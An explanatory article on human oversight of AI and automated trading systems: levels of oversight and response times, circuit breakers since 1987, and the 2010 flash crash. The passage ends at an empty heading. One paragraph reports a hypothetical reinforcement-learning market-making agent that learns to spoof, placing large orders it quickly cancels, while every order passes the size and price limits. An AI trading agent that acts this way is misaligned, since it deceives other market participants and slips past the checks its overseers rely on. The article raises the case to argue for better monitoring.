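# Human oversight of AI trading systems, from intervention within seconds to end-of-day review

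## The levels of oversight and the time each one takes

Human oversight of automated trading is the work people do to keep a trading system from causing harm. They set limits before it trades, approve its orders, watch it run, stop it, or review its trades afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of any AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it makes harm rarer and less severe. In trading, harm can build up within seconds, so the time each kind of oversight takes greatly affects how much harm it can prevent.

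Most of the well-known accidents since 1987 involved programs with fixed rules, not AI. They are still relevant to AI because a person has the same few seconds to stop a runaway system, whatever produced the orders.

### From signal to exchange

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually at a stated price or better. The *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021*, from the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the path of an ordinary investor's order. The order goes first to a broker-dealer, the firm that holds the investor's account. The broker-dealer sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a private venue that also matches buyers and sellers) or a market maker that trades away from the exchange, and one of these executes it. Large trading firms often skip the first step and connect their own systems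 to the exchange.

Most exchanges keep an order book, an electronic list of buy and sell orders waiting for a match. Suppose the lowest offer for a stock is 300 shares at $10.02. Someone who wants 300 shares at once pays $10.02 for each, but someone who wants 3,000 uses up that offer and has to buy the rest from higher-priced offers. Large or repeated orders move the price in this way, and they move it further when liquidity is low, meaning that the market cannot absorb many orders without a large change in price.

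A market maker is a firm that keeps both a bid and an offer in the order book, earning the gap between them and bearing the risk that the price moves against its holdings. The trading group Citadel (2020) explained in a paper on order cancellation that such a firm may need to raise both quotes after a buyer takes its offer, and that some firms routinely cancel the vast majority of their orders. Nobody could update quotes this way by hand across thousands of securities. The cancellations also make faults harder for a human overseer to spot, because a burst of them is normal for a market maker and not in itself a sign of a fault.

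Inside a trading firm the order has already come a long way before it reaches the book. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body whose members trade in wholesale markets, describes the path in four steps with an illustrative currency dealer:

1. The system takes in market prices, the dealer's own positions and text such as news and central bank data. A language model (an AI model that processes and generates text) turns the text into a signal of market mood.
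2. A layer of models uses the signals to forecast prices and client interest, to estimate what a trade will cost, and to compare the dealer's positions with the risk it is willing to bear.
3. Algorithms take those estimates, set prices for clients, and decide how, where and when to trade.
4. Automated checks compare every trade with limits on position, size and price before it goes ahead.

Checks of the last kind are pre-trade controls. They can be hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, or soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. The dealer's system runs all these checks outside the AI models, so a faulty model cannot disable or bypass them.

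### Rules, models and agents

A fixed-rule algorithm follows steps that a programmer wrote, such as "sell 2% of each minute's trading volume until 100,000 shares are gone". Even if the algorithm is fast and badly designed, an engineer can usually trace a wrong order to a rule. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) reports that European law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which computers set the parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". That definition covers both fixed rules and learned models.

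In an AI trading system, a learned model also influences prices, orders or execution. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. FMSB describes one algorithm that takes price and volume forecasts from an AI model but splits and schedules its orders by ordinary rules, so a bad forecast leads to poorly timed trades. It contrasts this with an order router in which AI picks the venue. Each choice is simple, but the router makes so many, so quickly, that it repeats an error many times before anyone looks.

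An AI agent goes further by planning and carrying out a chain of actions, such as research, decision and order, without approval at each step. In February 2026, after discussions with its members, FMSB reported that AI models in wholesale markets do not run with full autonomy and that it knew of no generative AI in direct trading. This is the industry's account of itself. Retail brokerage looks different. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) scored 26 systems in which a language model trades options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price).

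Of the 26 systems, 17 can execute trades with no mandatory human step. Of the 22 that can place orders, ten enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. The sample includes every broker interface the researchers found, every open-source project they found with at least 20 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and some lesser-known projects chosen for variety. The counts therefore show which designs are available, not how much money is traded through each.

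### Six levels and their times

The table lists the levels at which people can oversee AI trading systems. It is a synthesis, not a legal scheme, and the times are rough orders of magnitude that will vary by firm.

| Level | What people do | Typical time | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Choose maximum prices, sizes, positions and message rates, which software then enforces | Days or months to choose; milliseconds or less to apply | The order, before it leaves |
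| Approval of each order | Confirm or reject it | Seconds to minutes per order | The order, before it leaves |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Watch alerts, cancel waiting orders, halt the system | Seconds to minutes | Orders not yet executed, and all later ones |
| Intraday review of positions | Compare holdings and losses with the plan | Minutes to hours | The rest of the day's trading |
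| End-of-day or next-day review | Examine completed trades and alerts | Hours to a day | The next day's trading |
| Periodic validation | Retest models, limits and procedures | Weeks to a year | The design, and whether the system stays in use |

Others have proposed similar schemes with fewer levels. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes nested oversight at trading firms, with circuit breakers (automatic pauses in trading) that act within milliseconds, daily risk reviews, and quarterly governance updates. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign it. They also add a layer for compliance staff.

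The control in the top row of the table is strong mostly because a person makes the decision before trading begins. A person takes days to decide that no position may exceed $10m, and software then applies that limit in a fraction of a millisecond, thousands of times a day. Approval of each order requires a person to decide during trading. If a system sends 1,000 orders a second and a person needs ten seconds to consider each one, the firm needs 10,000 people. Approval is realistic for a few large orders a day, or for a retail customer whose agent proposes one trade in an afternoon.

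Live monitoring is also partly automated. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes stops that halt trading automatically once a portfolio has fallen by a set amount, such as 5% from its peak. The survey recommends using simple deterministic rules for these stops, because language models are too slow for decisions within a millisecond. A language model can then work out the cause afterwards. As a backup, a kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops new ones. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) treats this as the ultimate control, a typed command or an on-screen "panic" button that shuts down a whole system or its connection to the exchange.

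### In, on and after the loop

People who write about AI often describe these arrangements by where the human stands: "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define the terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, a role the paper compares to a gate. A person on the loop, whom the paper compares to a switch, can prevent, change or override the output of a process that runs by default without them.

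The test separates systems that look almost alike. One system might send an order only after a trader clicks "approve", while another gives the trader ten seconds to veto the order before sending it. If the trader leaves the desk, the first sends no orders and the second sends all of them. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority. Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, which seems right for a trading desk.

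They then sort the on-the-loop arrangements by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person watches in real time. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews logs or results periodically and can correct only the system's future behaviour. In anticipatory oversight, people set the permitted boundaries before the system operates and revise them based on how it behaves. Of these, only synchronous oversight can alter an individual decision. Whether a person acts in time depends on whether the check comes before the trade is executed. A manager who checks an overnight list of orders before the market opens is still in time hours later, while one who checks executed trades after a minute is too late. After-the-fact review is always asynchronous.

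One of Baum and Laux's examples fits trading closely, although they do not discuss trading themselves. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency acts too fast for the driver to correct it. The driver can influence the braking, if at all, only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. An algorithm that trades within microseconds is also too fast for people to correct as it acts, which is why oversight depends so heavily on limits set in advance.

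Baum and Laux's scheme also challenges the common assumption that requiring approval for every order is safest. A person who must approve each order but clicks without thinking is a necessary step in the process but isn't overseeing it. An attentive colleague with a stop button may give better protection. The argument is conceptual, and Baum and Laux ran no experiment to support it, but soft blocks show how easily approval could become unthinking. A soft block holds an order until someone clicks, so it formally requires human approval. In Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022, the trader dismissed the warnings and the order went out.

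Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the vocabulary of oversight in *Humanwashing*. Their title, modeled on "greenwashing", refers to the habit of labeling a product "human in the loop" to suggest safety without saying what the human does. They trace the phrase to robotics, where signals ran from a sensor to a controller and back to a motor, and a human could take a place on that circuit. Engineers of the period distinguished monitoring, which supplies information, from control, which changes what happens. Everyday speech blurs the two, since a colleague who is "kept in the loop" only gets the emails. A firm could truthfully say that a risk manager is in the loop when the manager receives a report each evening but cannot stop anything.

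They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* makes the complaint more exact by using computability theory to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and repeated exchange between person and machine. All three go by the same name but differ greatly in safety and legal status.

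In trading, outcomes feed back into decisions, because every execution changes the firm's position and may change the price, and both affect the next order. This part of the critique therefore fits trading poorly, since Wilson and colleagues argue that automated decision systems contain no real loop because the outcome does not routinely return to the source of the information. The rest of their critique stands, and people in finance share some of it. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members drawn largely from banks and technology companies noted that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly difficult as firms adopt agents and bring them closer to the market. They also discussed whether "human in the loop" needs a consistent definition. These were members' opinions, not the Bank's policy. In the meantime, it is useful to ask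 any firm whether an order waits for a person and, if not, how quickly a person can stop the next one.

### How much a fault can build up before it stops

Response time is the time from the start of a fault to the moment someone or something stops it. It has three parts that add up: detection, decision and action. With it, a short formula gives the size of the problem:

exposure when stopped = the smaller of (hard limit) and (rate of trading × response time)

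Exposure here means the total value of the unwanted trades. In an invented case, a faulty system sends $1m of orders a second, all on the same side of the market, and every order executes. An alert appears after 5 seconds, the longest delay European rules allow for such alerts. The person on duty needs 60 seconds to work out whether the alert is real and what to do. Pressing the button and cancelling the orders takes 1 second. The response time is 66 seconds, so the exposure is $66m.

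A hard limit of $10m on the total position would take effect after 10 seconds, when the person would have been looking at the alert for only 5.

The decision takes up nearly all of the 66 seconds. An instant alert would cut the exposure by $5m. Deciding in 10 seconds would cut it by $50m, to $16m, which is still over the limit. To stay under the limit, the whole human response would have to take less than 10 seconds. Hesitating is often sensible, though, because halting a healthy system in the middle of the day has its own costs.

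The limit has to apply to the running total. If the $1m a second consists of 1,000 orders of $1,000 each, a cap of $5,000 per order lets them all through, and the exposure still climbs to $66m. The loss on that exposure depends on how far the price moves. If the price moves 1% against the firm, it loses $660,000 on $66m of unwanted shares and $100,000 on $10m. In a thin market the faulty orders themselves move the price, so the loss can grow faster than the exposure.

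Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the same comparison more formally in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which they call preliminary. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. In their example of a trading agent, they compare the time needed to detect a problem and react with the time the agent takes to drift past a limit. A check once a minute fails when the drift takes seconds, however good the check is. Their numbers are illustrative, but this point doesn't depend on them.

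They also prove a stronger claim, that no amount of monitoring while the system runs can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and this assumption already contains much of the conclusion. A trade is partly reversible, because the firm can usually sell what it bought by mistake, but only at the price buyers are then offering.

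Members of the Bank of England panel discussed whether agentic systems may shorten the time between decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers are no longer suitable. If that happens, the rate of trading in the formula would rise, but a person would still need a minute to think.

### What the evening review is for

A regular session on the US stock exchanges lasts six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds. If the faulty system starts at the opening and nobody looks until the close, the formula gives a loss of $23.4bn. No firm would lose that much, because a hard limit, a broker's credit check or an empty account would stop the trading first. The end-of-day review would only record the loss. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites Aldridge and Krawciw, who argued in 2017, before trading agents existed, that trading within microseconds had become too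 fast for periodic risk management and that monitoring has to work on the same time scale as the trading.

Slow review is most useful when the damage is also slow. A model that has drifted might pay 0.01% too much on $50m of purchases a day, which costs $5,000 a day. No single trade looks odd, and no alert goes off. A reviewer who compares a month of trades with market prices finds the error after 20 trading days, when it has cost $100,000. The small daily loss limits the total despite the long response time. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as work on aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent future harm, and give retraining after model drift as an example.

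Some evidence only becomes available later. FMSB notes that it may be impossible to say which inputs led an AI model to a particular price forecast, but anyone can compare the forecast with the price that followed. For models that nobody can fully explain, a record of results is the most dependable evidence available, and it takes time to build.

Manipulation is often visible only across many orders. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders one intends to cancel to give others a false picture of supply or demand. FMSB describe a hypothetical market-making agent that learns by trial and reward and discovers that large orders on the opposite side of the book, quickly cancelled, help its real orders to trade. Nobody designed the agent to do this, and each order could pass every limit on size and price. Market makers also cancel most of their orders anyway. A reviewer who examines a day's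 orders, cancellations and trades together has a far better chance of seeing the pattern than someone watching a screen. FMSB want independent controls that look for such patterns. Some of these could run during the day, but judging whether an agent's conduct amounts to manipulation will rarely take less than a minute.

Review over longer periods also catches poor design, including in the limits. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* gives the example of a $128m limit and says an examiner should ask where it sits in the system, how often it rejected orders in past quarters, and what the procedure is when a client has a legitimate reason to trade more. A limit that has never rejected an order may be too loose to protect anyone, and only someone who goes through the records will notice.

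End-of-day review can be repetitive, and reviewers can doubt that it matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems outside finance, in a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed logs of an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. A redesigned interface relieved some of the monotony, but the doubt persisted. The study was small, and reviewing conversations with students differs greatly from overseeing trading. Still, an analyst who closes a queue of trading alerts every evening has much the same job, and will have the same doubt unless the findings reach the people who can change a limit or a model before the market next opens.

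## Market-wide trading halts since the crash of 1987

The market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading in all US shares when prices fall too far in a day, is one of the best-known limits that people set in advance. It came out of reviews of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%.

In January 1988, President Reagan received a report on the crash from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. Much of the argument at the time was about program trading, in which computers help investors trade baskets of shares at once. According to *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis* in the Los Angeles Times, new computerized techniques had turned a sell-off into a rout. The best known was portfolio insurance, in which a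 fund tried to limit its losses by following a formula for selling stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, as the market fell. Those sales pushed the price of futures below that of the shares, so other traders bought futures and sold shares. This pushed share prices down further, triggering more sales under the formula.

The formulas were fixed rules, not AI, and traders on the floor in Chicago still carried out the futures orders by voice. Having people handle the orders didn't help much, because none of them could see how much the other funds still had to sell.

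The commission recommended price limits and coordinated trading halts, as the Associated Press reported in *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). It argued that a market under that much pressure will stop with or without planned halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes the commission's warning about "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". John Phelan, who ran the New York Stock Exchange, accepted much of the commission's analysis but did not endorse additional halts.

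Trading halts are meant to give people time that a falling market doesn't. Potential buyers need to find out whether prices are falling on real news or only because other investors are forced to sell. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to find more cash as prices drop, and banks have to decide whether to lend it. A pension fund that thinks shares have become cheap still needs to approve a purchase and place the order. Connault, in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, quotes the official purpose in 1988, which included an "enhanced opportunity to assess information". Gould (1988), testifying for the President's Working Group that took up the Brady proposals, put more weight on protecting the financial system as a whole. The halts had to cover shares, options and futures together, since sellers shut out of one market would otherwise go to another.

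### Where to put the trigger

Choosing the threshold was difficult, and US exchanges have changed it several times. The first rule, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 19%). Because the exchanges had set the triggers in points, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading as the market rose. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by that October a 350-point fall was only 4.54%.

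On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell far enough to trigger the first trading halt at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices kept falling, and a second halt closed the market for the day at 3:30 p.m. SEC staff later concluded that the halts had been unnecessary. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little evidence that buyers had run out. The rule may have added to the selling, because traders knew after the first halt that a modest further fall would shut them out until the next morning.

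In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much higher, at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The present thresholds date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, a much broader index than the Dow.

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
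|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 can each stop the market only once a day. The process works as follows:

1. Before the market opens, a central data system calculates the three trigger values from the index at 4 p.m. on the previous trading day.
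2. From 9:30 a.m. the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with the triggers.
3. When the index crosses one, the system sends out a message. The exchange that lists each share then issues a halt for it, and the options exchanges stop as well.
4. During a 15-minute halt, many exchanges still let brokers send and cancel orders, which wait in a queue.
5. Each listing exchange reopens its shares with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at one price.

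People set the thresholds for a halt years earlier, so nobody has to decide anything on the day. The main exception in March 2020 was CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade. CME doesn't subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt messages, so its staff listened on an open conference call and stopped its markets by hand. This took about a minute for each of the four halts, and about 4,400 contracts in total traded during those delays.

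### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger four times in eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread and governments began to shut down parts of the economy.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
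| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. Futures had already fallen to their own limit overnight.

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, then studied the four days with advisers from six investment and trading firms. This Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but on the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together traded about as much as a normal January opening. The group took this as a sign that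 the halts hadn't driven buyers and sellers away. Prices also moved less from second to second after trading resumed.

There is strong evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that it calmed anyone, because nobody knows how markets would have behaved on those days without a halt. Volatility often subsides after an extreme burst anyway. Those judging the rule also included the exchanges that run it and firms that trade under it. The World Federation of Exchanges reached a similarly favourable conclusion about the same four halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, but it is the exchanges' own industry group.

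CME has since begun reopening its stock-index futures 10 minutes into a 15-minute halt, so share traders can see five minutes of futures prices before their own market reopens.

### China in 2016 and the magnet effect

China had a much worse experience. Its circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, the two days that Wang, Kim and colleagues examine in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. On 7 January the session lasted about half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

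Critics in China complained that the thresholds were too low and too close together. SEC staff had made the same criticism of the American rule after 1997. Once a 5% fall had halted the market and trading had resumed, a further 2% fall would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a good reason to do it immediately.

In what economists call the magnet effect, traders rush to sell before a halt, and their selling makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which this happens without panic. Some investors in the model are more optimistic than others and borrow to hold more shares. While the market is open, they can sell as prices fall to keep their debts under control. They can't sell during a halt, so they sell shares to cut their borrowing as one approaches. The more pessimistic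 investors will buy only at lower prices.

An investor who puts in $1m of her own money and borrows $3m to hold $4m of shares would lose all her own money if the shares fell 25%. She might accept that risk while she can sell at any moment, but not if a halt could stop her from selling while bad news arrives. If trading halts when the market is down 7%, it therefore makes sense for her to sell at 6%. If many investors are in her position, their selling pushes the market down to 7% and triggers the halt.

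In the model, as the market nears the trigger, prices become much more volatile, trading surges, and large falls become more likely. Chen and colleagues report that their analysis of market data supports these predictions. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices. In the published paper, the results on investors' overall welfare are mixed, and Chen and colleagues don't conclude that halts are always harmful.

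The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found no evidence of one at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07%, then rebounded before reaching the 7% trigger. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. On all four halt days the index kept falling after trading resumed, which the group took to mean that prices were heading for a level unrelated to the trigger. Before the pandemic, an SEC advisory subcommittee had cited China in suggesting that the first US trigger return to 10%. The one person who served on both bodies no longer saw a need for the change after March 2020.

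This evidence doesn't refute the model, though, because the magnet effect concerns how prices behave as a halt approaches, and we can infer little about that from where they go afterwards. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so traders had little time to react to an approaching trigger. Only the halt on 18 March offers a real test, because the market fell for about two hours before it. In the minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. This is some evidence against a rush to sell, but it comes from a single afternoon. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which the market has never reached.

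The length of the halt may explain some of the difference between the two countries. A 15-minute wait only inconveniences most investors, but being unable to trade until the next day can ruin someone with large debts. China's second threshold closed the market for the day after a fall of only 7%, whereas the US rule does so at 20%. If this explanation is right, the magnet effect is a real danger, and a badly placed threshold makes it much worse. Researchers still know little about the best design, and *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as poorly understood and too little studied.

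South Korea now provides far more data. Its main market stops for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has been down at least 8% for one minute. The halt on 6 November 2026 was the year's 11th according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026), but the news agency Yonhap counted ten. The index recovered a little that day and closed down 6.02%, according to the International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. On 28 July, it closed down 10.84% despite a halt.

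Korea also has a "sidecar", a five-minute stop that applies only to program trading and so is closer to a control on automated trading. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 of these stops on the main market by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Critics say traders hurry to act before the stop begins. A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial, *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*, added that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood the market afterwards. The United States dropped its version in 1999.

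### Why these halts miss a faulty system

A market-wide circuit breaker measures only how far an index has fallen. If a company makes up 1% of the S&P 500 and a faulty program drives its share price to zero, the index falls by 1% and trading continues. The US rule also has no trigger for a rise, so it would not stop a program that pushes prices up by buying by mistake. The Associated Press reported in *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November 2026, its worst day since April 2025, but even that drop was well short of the first threshold.

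This insensitivity is partly deliberate. The Working Group considered using a single traded product as the trigger instead of an index, but its industry members strongly opposed this because a brief imbalance of orders can distort one product's price. This had happened on 21 December 2020, when a burst of orders pushed the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. Stopping the whole market for that would not have made sense, and exchanges have separate price limits for individual securities. But a faulty trading system might also cause a sudden jump in one product, so any halt designed for AI agents would need a different trigger.

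A halt also does not shut down a trading firm's own programs. Where exchanges accept orders during the 15-minute halt, a faulty program can keep submitting them, and the reopening auction will include them. The firm's engineers might use the time to find the fault, but only if they already know something is wrong.

Even if a firm's trading system fails during a market-wide fall, the halt may come far too late to protect the firm. On 18 March 2020 the market began to drop at around 10:45 a.m. and reached the trigger for a halt 131 minutes later. A faulty system sending $1m of orders a second from the start of that fall, with nothing else to stop it, would have traded about $7.9bn before the halt.

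## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Dow lost 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules, and AI has no part in any of the main accounts of the crash. The crash is still relevant to the oversight of AI because automatic controls and people both intervened within the same few minutes, and what each did is unusually well documented.

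Much of that record comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which staff of the SEC and its counterpart for futures markets, the CFTC, published on 30 September 2010. They found that buyers became scarce first in a single futures contract and then in hundreds of individual shares and funds.

### An order with no price limit

The contract was the E-mini, CME's main future on the S&P 500. Each one was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The Dow had lost 500 points in the previous three days and was down 272 before the crash began, a Nasdaq executive told a Senate committee (Noll, 2010). By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6bn in the early morning to $2.65bn.

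At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, to protect its shares against a further fall. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum time to complete the sale.

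Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, told the same Senate committee how a client chooses the settings for this kind of program. The client uses a drop-down menu to select a time period, the maximum share of market volume the trades may represent, and how much of the order other traders can see. The client then clicks "OK", and the program begins sending orders.

The 9% limit was set in advance, but it was the wrong kind of limit, because a cap on a seller's share of volume restrains the seller only while volume stays steady. The same company had sold on this scale before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, an average of fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the whole order of 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute.

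### How volume fed on itself

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that buy and sell many times a minute, and they rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 p.m. they had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Over the next three minutes they cut this by about 2,000 to reduce their risk, but they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while doing so, mostly passing the same positions back and forth. The regulators' staff called this "hot potato" trading. Few of these trades brought in an investor who wanted to keep the contracts, but all of them counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold faster.

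A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. Suppose also that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in total, including the first sale, as traders pass it on. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + *k* × *S*)

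If the first buyer keeps every contract, *k* is 1 and the program settles at about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles at about 3,270, and at ten times it settles at 18,000. Above roughly 11 there is no steady rate, and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The model is simpler than the real market, where traders were also passing around contracts from other sellers, but it explains why 9%, which sounds modest, offered so little protection.

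| Time (p.m., New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders begin to sell; the E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls a further 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | CME's Stop Logic pauses the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading in the E-mini resumes and its price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
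| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes. Its rule took no account of price, so it sold fastest while prices were already recovering.

### Five seconds in Chicago

In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Buy orders in the order book had fallen to about $58m, less than 1% of the morning's level, leaving almost nobody to absorb the next large sale.

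CME's Stop Logic is designed to prevent a chain reaction of stop orders. An investor who wants to limit losses can leave a stop order, which becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. That sale may push the price down to the next investor's level and trigger another sale. CME's computers check whether the stop orders about to execute would move the price beyond a set distance. If they would, CME stops matching orders for a few seconds, though traders can still enter, change and cancel them.

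The pause in E-mini trading began at 2:45:28 p.m. and lasted five seconds. In that time, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in the E-mini reopened after five seconds, when someone who needs a minute to judge an alert would have been only a twelfth of the way through. A trader who had already decided to buy after a large fall could have sent the order with one click, and a nervous seller could have cancelled one. But nobody could have found out why prices were falling, asked a manager and then made a new decision. The response during the pause must therefore have come from programs and from people who had already made up their minds.

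The pause also did little to slow the fund company's program directly. If trading was otherwise even, five seconds without trades would reduce the previous minute's volume, and therefore the program's sales, by about 8%. The pause's main effect was probably to let buy orders collect while no trades could fill them.

It is uncertain how much the pause helped. CME Group argued in a letter that the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while share prices kept dropping, and that the pause helped the recovery. The timing supports that view, but CME designed the mechanism and had an interest in praising it. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CFTC staff found that the gap between bids and offers quickly returned to normal afterwards, but that the order book held far fewer orders than before. The E-mini could also have been close to its lowest point anyway, and one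 episode is not enough to determine the pause's effect.

Much of the buying that lifted prices came over the following minutes. In the 23 minutes from 2:45 p.m., traders who were building up positions rather than passing contracts on bought a net total of more than 110,000 contracts, over 12 times as many as in the same interval on the previous three days. The pause may have stopped the fall long enough for these investors to react after trading resumed, rather than during the pause itself.

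Members of the regulators' joint advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short in future, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME still relies on automatic pauses. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes a related CME mechanism, Velocity Logic, which stops trading in a contract when its price moves too far too fast. Velocity Logic took effect several times on 9 April 2025.

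A person at the fund company had far longer than five seconds to act. The program ran for 13 minutes before the pause, and the steep fall began more than four minutes before it. Someone watching closely could have taken a full minute to think and still stopped the program before the pause.

That person might not have wanted to stop the program. It was selling at the rate its user had chosen, so nothing on the screen would have looked like a malfunction. The fund company was selling because it feared a falling market, so the fall could have seemed a reason to continue. A price limit would have removed the need for that judgment. If the company had set the program to stop once the E-mini fell 2% from its starting price, the program would have stopped well before 2:45 p.m., and staff could then have decided calmly whether to resume.

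### When cautious people left the market

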